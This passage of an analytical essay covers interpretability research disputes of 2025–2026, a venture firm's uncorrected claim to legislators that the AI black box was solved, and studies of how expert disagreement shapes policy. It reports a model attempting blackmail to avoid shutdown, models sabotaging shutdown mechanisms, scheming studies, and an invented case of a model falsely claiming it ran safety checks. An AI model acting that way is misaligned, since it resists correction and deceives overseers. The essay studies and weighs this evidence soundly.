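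Both governments took some positions that the firm favoured. The Commerce Department finished its review of open models in 2024 without recommending restrictions, as PBS reported in *White House says no need to restrict open source AI for now*. In Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, an investor who had given evidence to the Lords interpreted their report as a rejection of "safety panic" and of rules that protect large companies from competition. Neither result should be credited to the black-box claim, because the firm and many others also made arguments about competition, national security and academic research. Policymakers could have accepted those arguments while disbelieving what they had read about interpretability.

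Accounts of how industries mislead governments usually concern exaggerated doubt, as with tobacco. Here the firm exaggerated certainty, so anyone watching only for exaggerated doubt would have missed it. The firm wanted much the same policy, though. "Nobody knows whether this is dangerous" and "experts have already dealt with the danger" can both be used to argue that new rules can wait.

### Where the corrections went

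By June 2024 Carmack and Casado had both conceded on the social network X that the statement was false. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" but said he didn't care much about the issue. If Anyone Builds It reports that Casado admitted this when pressed. Its authors know of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to tell either government that the statement was false. The copy of Casado's statement on Schumer's website has no correction attached.

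The claim is in official records, but the corrections are in social media posts, forum comments and a book's website. People who already followed the subject would have seen both. A parliamentary researcher who looks up the evidence in five years will find a confident statement from a well-known investor, with no sign that one of the firm's partners no longer stands by it.

The claim would have been easy to correct. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) printed an email address for correspondence in its report. Casado had also shared a stage with one of the four senators who hosted the forums, as his firm's transcript *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (2024) shows, so the firm had a way to reach the Senate.

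In December 2024 Casado published an opinion article in Fortune, *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. He had already asked for policy based on evidence in his Senate statement, where he complained that people who predict disaster offer "minimal or no data". That standard is fair, but the statement included no data for its claim about the black box. A senator applying the standard would have asked which advances Casado meant, which models researchers had tried them on, and who had checked the results.

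## The public dispute of 2025 and 2026 among interpretability researchers

The researchers who corrected Andreessen Horowitz agreed that the black box problem remained unsolved but had no common plan for solving it. In 2025 and 2026 they argued in public about how much of a model anyone can hope to understand and which parts to study.

### How much understanding to aim for

In April 2025, Amodei took one of the most hopeful positions. He wanted the equivalent of a very precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He wrote that this goal had often felt distant, but recent breakthroughs had convinced him that there was a real chance of success. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He worried mainly about time, because AI was advancing faster than the effort to understand it.

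A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to detect users who wanted help with something harmful. They trained detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on others, including *jailbreaks*, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. An ordinary probe may fail on unfamiliar prompts if it has learned a quirk of the training set. The team hoped a detector built from sparse autoencoder features would do better, because a feature for harmful intent should track the harm itself.

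Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary probe, which used all the numbers in the activation and was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, but it was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when the team trained them on the autoencoder's copies of the activations, so the copies were apparently missing some of the useful information. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

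This result counted against one tool, but a probe, which also uses a model's activations, worked. If a probe flags a company's model, the company can't use this result to discredit the probe.

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that pursuing mechanistic interpretability was a mistake. A large model can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They prefer to start with broad patterns in the activations that correspond to behaviours such as lying, and to focus less on the small parts. Hendrycks had helped to develop this approach, called *representation engineering*, so he had an interest in promoting it. Representation engineering also produces findings from inside the model, so the article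 does not argue that nothing inside a model can reveal a lie.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University responds to a similar argument by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, which should make them comparatively easy to study. That is true, but being able to record every number in a model doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists. A better reply is that a partial explanation can be useful. For example, Transluce's researchers found out why a Llama model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9 without explaining the rest of the model.

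DeepMind's team then changed its whole programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and six colleagues, December 2025) described a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether the arrival of human-level AI goes well, prefers those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress by experiment. For example, a pragmatic researcher might train a model to keep a secret and see which method extracts it most reliably, without trying to explain everything the model does to keep it. Josh Engels, who had led the study of dark matter, co-wrote the paper.

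Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that behaviour sometimes can't settle a question about a model, such as whether it is honest or only pretending to be. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program and inspect every value, and less ambitious methods to having the program print a few values as it runs. His group had trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits these models used for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But these models are much more expensive to train and run, so nobody would use them in place of Claude or ChatGPT.

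Both programmes would like complete explanations, but they disagree about whether researchers can get them in time and how much partial explanations can achieve until then. The pragmatic side would have reason to reconsider if ambitious methods solved a practical problem that probes couldn't. Gao's side would have reason to reconsider if simple methods kept catching pretence that researchers had planted in a model, including kinds they hadn't trained the methods to find.

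Anthropic's team described its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to concentrate on breaking models into components and explaining how these work together, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

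Lindsey argues that internal evidence is becoming more necessary because the text that models write is becoming less informative. The team lowered the priority of a complete explanation partly so that it could monitor activations sooner, although a critic could describe this as Anthropic giving up on looking inside its models.

### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

The other argument was about whether to study a model's own neurons or learned features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. The best-known example of a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things is one in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers attributed this to superposition and assumed that which concepts share a neuron is more or less arbitrary.

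In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues that researchers had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce. He told MIT Technology Review that the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, the neuron detects one feature and should also respond to V shapes in other objects, which superposition gives no reason to expect.

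Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the model was storing the car feature across the dog neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so it can't be storing anything. He knows of no published circuit that does store a feature across other neurons and retrieve it later.

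His best evidence comes from training new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture but kept the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, they should still have been hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones, with a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger model had several.

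This is a fairly direct test of superposition, and superposition seems to fail it in these image models. The implications for language models are less clear. An image classifier of this type sorts pictures into about 1,000 categories, while a language model has to deal with Bible verses, tax law and San Francisco's coffee shops. It could therefore have too many concepts to represent each one separately, even if an image model doesn't.

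For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary study of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

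The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's neurons detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He calls this *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch sprouting smaller branches. A sceptic could object that a clever enough person can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Cammarata answers that researchers can watch a neuron develop during training and see whether the steps happened in that order. This is a good check but takes much more work than reading a list of the texts that activate a neuron. He also warns that the percentage changes with the threshold and that nobody should treat it as precise.

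In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called *experts*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe each neuron, and a language model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. But the comparison passages were random, so a vague description could pass this test, as it could the one that can't distinguish "deception" from "villains". The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a vague description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have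 several unrelated functions.

On LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but noted that nobody outside the big companies knows whether it applies to those companies' private models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a subnetwork that is always switched on. Including it raises the share of neurons that Qwen keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

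The experiment doesn't support the full claim in that post's title. Needing 286,000 neurons to process one token doesn't make any of them unreadable, and the group hasn't yet tested the 90% claim. But the result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about length. Even if each neuron's description were only one line long, a complete account of how the model processed a single token would fill a shelf of books.

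*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, also favours neurons. It examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times, so this claim is weaker than it may appear. One of their neurons adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, so two unrelated subjects activate it even though its output is the same.

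In the second part, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Unlike sparse autoencoder features, neurons also have the advantage of not depending on the seed of a second network, so two teams studying the same model are studying the same neurons.

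Anthropic as a whole has not returned to neurons. Shone and Dunlap's work was part of its Fellows Program. Three months earlier, another Anthropic paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), had described neurons in the traditional way, as contributing to several features depending on the context. Some of this difference could come from definitions, as the John neuron shows.

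### "Most neurons" and "less than 0.01%"

Cammarata's essay got far more attention than most interpretability research. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, praised it, and an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Altman and Cammarata may therefore have a commercial interest in the work's success, but this does not weaken the essay's evidence.

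Some headlines went well beyond the essay. The Chinese site Leiphone (2026) declared in one that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. That percentage matches the figure for the last layer of an image model, not the estimate for language models. In South Africa, van Rooyen's *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (2026) did report that local experts considered the findings unverified.

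MIT Technology Review also quoted sceptics, according to Newsroom America's summary. Potts said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. None of the three is hostile to interpretability. Nanda leads an interpretability team, and Potts has defended the field against people who consider it hopeless.

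Readers might reasonably wonder how 90% and less than 0.01% can both be right. The figures in this dispute count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | Neurons that are easy to interpret | Last layer of Cammarata's retrained image models |
| About 90% | Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B |
| 7.8% | Expert neurons the model keeps when its error may rise by 2.9% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
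| About 1% or less | Cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | Shone and Dunlap's samples |
| Less than 0.01% | Inner workings that researchers understand | The best models |

A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons. Suppose researchers have correctly described 900,000 of the neurons and, for 40 million of the pairs, worked out how the two neurons affect each other. They would understand 90% of the neurons but only 0.008% of the pairs, so they could know what most of the neurons do and still not know how the model produces its output.

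Newsroom America's summary leaves out how Hilton arrived at his figure, so this is only one way the two could be compatible. He may set a high standard because of the research at ARC. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of using the algorithm a model has learned to calculate how often it would fail catastrophically, without seeing it fail. A list of what each neuron does would be far from enough for that calculation. Cammarata conceded much of the point, saying that some people had taken his claims too far and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

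Both percentages are also rough. Cammarata's depends on his threshold, and Hilton's depends on what would count as fully understanding a model, which nobody has defined. I read "less than 0.01%" as a vivid way of saying "almost none of it", not as a measurement.

### Quoting one argument in another

These researchers disagreed about what the field should work on and about whether neurons or learned features are the better unit of analysis. The disagreement over the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer was instead about whether a particular finding was true, and so is the one over why Llama claims to be conscious. Researchers can settle disputes about a finding, if at all, only with evidence about the specific model and experiment.

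Here is an invented example of how a critic could confuse them. Suppose a government institute reports that a company's model gives users answers that falsely state it has run safety checks. A probe flags these answers, and removing one direction from the model's real activations stops them, while removing random directions doesn't. The company replies: "Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer AI models. A Stanford professor calls the latest claims in this field a hunch, and experts say that we understand less than 0.01% of how these systems work."

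The company could support each part of this reply with a real source, but none of it is a reason to doubt the institute's finding. DeepMind's team moved towards tools that work in practice, and in its own test the ordinary probe was the one that worked. Potts was talking about Cammarata's essay. The institute has tested one direction, and it can do that without understanding the rest of the model.

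The argument about neurons wouldn't help the company either. If neurons turn out to be the right unit, the institute might have to redescribe its direction as a combination of several neurons, perhaps one for software tests and another for reassuring people. But removing the direction would still stop the false answers.

The company could fairly use the same sources to challenge some other findings. If the institute had detected the lies only with a sparse autoencoder feature, DeepMind's results would be a good reason to ask for an ordinary probe as well. Hilton's remark would be a strong objection if the institute had searched a model and reported that there was no deception.

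Companies could misuse the optimistic claims just as easily. A developer might announce that "90% of our model's neurons are understood" and imply that nothing dangerous could be hidden in the model. In the model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata can't yet explain would number 40,000 to 80,000. Even the readable poles could work together in a way nobody had noticed.

In the remarks that MIT Technology Review reported, Potts, Hilton and Nanda objected to a general claim about how readable models are, not to evidence that a particular model had lied, so they did not make the company's mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott also made a general argument, about where researchers should put their effort. To use any of these arguments against a particular finding, a critic would have to show that the argument applies to it, for example because the finding depends on a sparse autoencoder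 or is presented as covering the whole model.

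## Whether expert disagreement makes policymakers think the science is unsettled

A company that quotes an argument about neurons to discredit evidence of lying can succeed if it leaves a legislator thinking that experts disagree and a decision can wait, even if it doesn't convince the researchers it quotes. Researchers have studied how easily people come to think experts disagree about climate change, vaccines and economics. None of the experiments described here used a finding from inside an AI model, and most tested members of the public rather than officials.

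### What one dissenting expert does

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how much scientists seemed to agree about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume almost all scientists agree unless told otherwise. A senator reading about a deception feature for the first time might also assume that scientists agree about it, in which case hearing from the first sceptic would make the senator much more doubtful of the evidence and less willing to act on it.

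Newspapers often quote one expert on each side, whatever the balance of expert opinion. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect using a real panel of economists who regularly vote on policy statements. The economists largely agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). They were split on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed).

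Each of Koehler's 393 participants saw the exact percentages for one of four such statements. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Koehler told these participants how he had chosen the comments, so a careful reader could have ignored the comments when judging how far the panel agreed.

Even so, participants who read the comments saw less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists accepted, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The effect was modest. By a standard statistical measure, the way the comments blurred the difference between agreed and disputed statements accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement and 2% of the variation in answers about policy. Participants also rated the case for using expert opinion in policy higher when the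 economist who agreed spoke first (3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the dissenter did (2.87).

Koehler suggests several possible reasons. People may not fully consider that the dissenter speaks for only 2% of the panel, or seeing two opposing opinions may pull their estimates towards the middle. The conflict itself may also make everything seem less certain.

The comments changed perceived agreement very little on the two statements that actually divided the economists. In interpretability, a reporter who adds a sceptic to a story about whether neurons are the right unit of analysis will lead readers to think, correctly, that researchers disagree. Adding a sceptic would be much more misleading in a story about a well-supported result, such as the finding that removing a certain direction from an open model stops it from refusing requests.

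Repeated exposure may do more harm than any one story. In another of Koehler's experiments, participants read summaries of what critics thought of several films. Adding one very positive and one very negative review to each summary lowered participants' average rating of how much the critics agreed from 3.63 to 2.53, or about one standard deviation. Participants also became somewhat less certain that reviews could separate good films from mediocre ones. Someone who always sees interpretability claims paired with a sceptic's quote could similarly come to think less of the whole field, including the parts that nobody disputes.

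Journalists can try to prevent this by reporting where most experts stand. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement stressing the broader agreement among experts. But the comments still influenced Koehler's participants even though they could see the exact percentages, so reporting the consensus probably reduces the problem without removing it.

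### From perceived agreement to support for a policy

If doubt about scientific agreement weakens support for a policy, correcting that doubt should strengthen support. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,527 people. Before the experiment, participants underestimated the 97% agreement among climate scientists by an average of 12 percentage points. The researchers then told some of them the true figure and compared their answers with those of people who had read an unrelated message.

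They report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column of the table converts each effect into a percentage, assuming answers follow a bell curve. A message with no effect would score 50%.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Share of the comparison group that the average reader of the message would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
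| Belief that humans are causing climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message substantially changed what people thought scientists believed, slightly changed what they believed themselves, and had little or no effect on their support for action. Većkalov and colleagues describe their evidence against an effect on support as weak, and some earlier studies, mostly in the United States, found such an effect. A second version of the message, which added that 88% of climate experts surveyed call climate change a crisis, had no greater effect on support. However, each participant read only one message, and most had degrees.

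This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few dissenting experts can defeat a policy, but it doesn't directly contradict Aklin and Urpelainen. People's views on climate policy also depend on things like petrol prices and party loyalty, which a sentence about scientists doesn't change. Few people have any view on whether a regulator should delay a product because of a probe, so expert opinion might have more influence there. Većkalov and colleagues did find that the message changed perceived agreement more among people less familiar with it.

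Surveys show a stronger link, but it is harder to interpret. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, found that people who thought scientists disagreed about global warming were less certain it was happening and less supportive of climate policy. However, some of them may have disliked the policies first, then come to believe that scientists were divided because it justified their opposition.

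### Disagreement and stated uncertainty

Researchers can describe the same weakness in a finding in different ways. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, and a deception probe could have all of them. Researchers might disagree about whether it works (*consensus uncertainty*). It might wrongly flag somewhere between 2% and 6% of honest answers (*technical uncertainty*). Perhaps nobody has tested it on lies a model tells unprompted (*deficient uncertainty*). Future research could always overturn current views of it (*scientific uncertainty*).

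The review covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Uncertainty reduced belief or credibility in some of them, and most of those had presented it as disagreement. Disagreement never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. So a company that wanted people to doubt a probe would do better to tell them that "experts are divided" than to quote the probe's false alarm rate, even if that rate was the more serious problem.

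Later work makes this difference look less clear. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined the results of 43 articles. Disagreement increased people's sense that a subject was uncertain (*d* = 0.41) much more than error ranges did (0.13). But both made attitudes slightly more negative (0.12 for disagreement and 0.15 for error ranges), and neither clearly affected credibility. The 0.15 figure comes from only three studies, so it isn't strong evidence against the earlier review. No type of uncertainty clearly affected what people intended to do.

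The effect of disagreement may also depend on the topic. *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested the four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans. Disagreement had a small negative effect for climate change but not for genetically modified food. Nobody knows which of these topics AI would resemble more.

Researchers sometimes worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect. Most of the studies used invented communicators, so people may react differently to a company or institute they already know. Still, the overall result is a good reason for interpretability researchers to publish their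 false alarm rates and the range of results across seeds.

Experts shouldn't use a number to hide a real disagreement. A probe used in accounting software might wrongly flag only 4% of honest answers as deceptive, while its developers and critics still disagree about whether it detects deception or the topic of deception. A legislator who heard only the 4% figure would have accurate information but wouldn't know about the dispute.

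### Tobacco, climate and an argument that may be true

Some industries have deliberately promoted disagreement. An executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was the company's product. Gustafson and Rice cite the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on how people used the idea of "unsettled science" to mislead the public about tobacco and climate research. Ding and colleagues write that organised opponents of climate laws used the same strategy when they tried to persuade the public that climate scientists widely disagreed.

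These campaigns disputed conclusions that most of the relevant scientists had accepted on strong evidence. Interpretability researchers have no such consensus on many of the points in this dispute, including whether to study neurons or learned features and how much of a model anyone can understand, so a lobbyist who tells a senator that this science is unsettled may be right.

Disagreement about interpretability is easier to misuse than disagreement about smoking was. The tobacco companies had to pay for research and find scientists who would support them. A company that wants to cast doubt on a finding from inside a model can quote honest researchers who have never heard of the finding. Bad faith would also be harder to show, because every quotation would be real.

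Researchers who disagree about interpretability as a field can still agree about a particular finding, so the question of whether the field is settled is too broad to help anyone decide what to do about a specific model. A regulator with evidence that a model lies should ask whether researchers dispute that evidence and, if so, which part.

Policymakers can reasonably act on a finding before it is settled. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company £10 million but prevent £200 million of damage if the model is deceptive. The delay is worth it if the chance of deception is above 5% (10/200). An official whose estimate falls from 80% to 40% after hearing that experts disagree should still order the delay. But if the only way to prevent the same damage were a ban that cost £120 million, the chance would have to be above 60%, and the same fall would reverse the decision. Expert disagreement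 therefore matters more for drastic measures than for cheap ones, which is one reason for regulators to have some cheap ones available.

### What peers said about AI in two debates

Politicians may react to disagreement differently from the public because they have staff and their job includes weighing competing claims. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials across the United States. That experiment didn't concern AI models' internals, so the best available evidence of how politicians respond to disputes about interpretability is what legislators say when they discuss AI.

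On 8 January 2026, the House of Lords debated how to keep advanced AI safe and controllable (Hansard, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz had told a Lords committee about two years earlier that the black box problem was solved, but nobody in the debate seemed to believe it. Lord Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic as saying that people understand "maybe" 3% of how AI systems work. Baroness Foster said that even developers don't understand modern AI systems, because they grow them rather than build them piece by piece.

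Neither of them treated this ignorance as a reason to wait. Goldsmith wanted the government to support a ban on developing superintelligence until someone knows how to control it, and Foster wanted regulation. The tobacco strategy relies on people inferring that if scientists don't know, governments shouldn't act. These peers made the opposite inference, which is reasonable when the thing nobody understands is the product itself. (If doctors don't know what a pill does, that is hardly an argument for selling it.)

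No speaker mentioned interpretability by name or cited a finding from inside a model. The evidence they gave of models misbehaving was behavioural. Goldsmith described an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that it would be shut down. This fits Greenblatt's argument that only behavioural evidence can persuade a wide range of people, although the peers may just have been unaware of any other kind.

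Lord Clement-Jones told the House that, according to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, systems in experiments had chosen their own preservation over human safety. Other researchers had already disputed a claim of this type. In one study, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Gupta and colleagues report that Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. Clement-Jones didn't mention the dispute, so in this case the disagreement didn't reach legislators and couldn't make them think the science was unsettled.

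Baroness Bennett came closest to treating expert disagreement as a reason for doubt. She said she started out somewhat sceptical because many experts think there is a lot of hype about human-level AI, and a growing number think language models will never achieve it. She then spent most of her speech on other risks, such as power cuts and damaged undersea cables. But the disagreement she cited was about what future systems will be able to do, and she didn't use it to dismiss evidence about an existing model.

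Lord Leong, replying for the government, also mentioned "considerable debate" about when human-level AI might arrive. He said that without a shared scientific understanding, the government risked either underreacting to threats or restricting innovation too much. His main response to the uncertainty was to fund more research, including up to £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI controllable. A sceptic could call this postponing a decision, and several peers complained that the government had promised binding rules and not delivered them.

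When the Lords discussed AI regulation again on 4 June, Lord Harper asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd, why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate (Hansard, 2026). She answered that AI has a wide range of uses and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. She didn't say that the science was unsettled. The government may have had other reasons, but this was an obvious opportunity to cite scientific disagreement if it had wanted an excuse.

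In the same debate, two peers drew opposite conclusions from facts neither disputed. Anthropic had held Claude Mythos back from general release and let the UK's AI Security Institute test it. Lord Young argued that this showed AI companies have a commercial incentive to make safety a priority, so new rules were unnecessary. Lord Watson argued that a greedier company might have released the model, so the country couldn't rely on companies to do the right thing. Even if researchers had agreed completely about what happens inside Mythos, that wouldn't have settled the peers' disagreement.

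### The advisers

In both debates, peers and ministers put a lot of trust in the AI Security Institute. Lloyd said it had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards. Lord Tarassenko wanted a law to make the institute independent, so that it could advise Parliament on whether AI systems designed by other AI systems were safe to use. If legislators can rely on such advice, they can leave it to the institute to judge whether a dispute about transcoders matters.

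In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of whom worked at the institute, criticised studies of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They compared these studies with 1970s research that tried to teach apes language. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, Summerfield's group argued that both fields had relied on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to their subjects, and used words for mental states without good enough reason.

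The critics mostly targeted behavioural evidence, such as transcripts of models in invented scenarios, so a developer can't cite them to show that findings from inside a model are uniquely unreliable. If anything, their criticism is a reason to want evidence beyond transcripts, although a probe with a badly chosen label would have the same problem.

Employing these critics doesn't seem to have slowed the institute down. It tightened its own tests after the July 2026 incident, and in October it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning". That phrase also attributes a rather human trait to a model, but the institute based it on controlled experiments, which are much better evidence than an anecdote. The institute seems to have treated the criticism as advice about how to do such research. This is a single example, and it doesn't show what the institute would do if the main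 evidence came from inside a model.

Legislators also take advice from campaign groups. Lord Fairfax, who opened the January debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. Baroness Ritchie said its briefings had led her to understand that "no technical solution is in sight". By June, according to Lord Watson, more than 100 parliamentarians had joined its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. ControlAI has a position to promote, as Andreessen Horowitz did. Its briefings may still be accurate, but a peer who wanted to know the state of interpretability would have reason to ask someone else as well.

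These two debates therefore fit the claim that officials rely on advisers better than the claim that they lose confidence in the science when they hear experts disagree. But nobody in either debate had to decide what to do about a particular finding from inside a model. When a regulator has to make that decision, the developer's lawyers will have time to collect every doubt that interpretability researchers have expressed, and the regulator will need someone who can tell which of those doubts apply to the finding.

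The AI Security Institute may not always be able to help, because developers decide how much access it gets to their private models. Tarassenko also pointed out that the institute is only a unit within a government department, so a future government could close it or change its purpose overnight. His bill to prevent this wasn't chosen in the ballot that decides which members' bills get time for debate.

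Even if advisers helped a minister understand a dispute perfectly, the minister could struggle to act if voters thought the experts were hopelessly divided. Millner and Ollivier (2015) argue that politicians probably can't support policies that conflict with what most people believe. They add that these beliefs can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with science. The share of Americans who thought the climate had been warming fell from 78% in July 2006 to 57% in October 2009, with no comparable change in what scientists knew.

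Legislators could understand expert opinion better by asking narrower questions. Javeline argues in *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion* that the current ways of bringing science into policymaking are flawed. Legislators could instead follow the example of the panel of economists that Koehler used for his experiment. A similar panel of interpretability researchers could vote on statements such as "removing this direction stops this model from giving false answers" and "researchers will be able to explain most of a large model within five years". They might largely agree on the first and split evenly on the second. A company could still quote someone who doubts the second, but it would be much easier to see that the doubt did not apply to the first.

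Researchers could also test directly whether officials can tell which disagreements matter. *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?* (Lee 2021) surveyed a random sample of American state and local policymakers, so researchers can reach such officials. An experiment could show all of them the same evidence that a model had lied, based on a probe and on removing one direction in its activations. One group would read nothing else. A second would read an expert's objection that the probe also flags sarcasm, and a third would read an expert's opinion that nobody will ever fully understand large models. The objection about sarcasm should make officials less confident in the probe. If the other opinion reduced their confidence just as much, a company could make them doubt the evidence by citing a disagreement that has no bearing on it.
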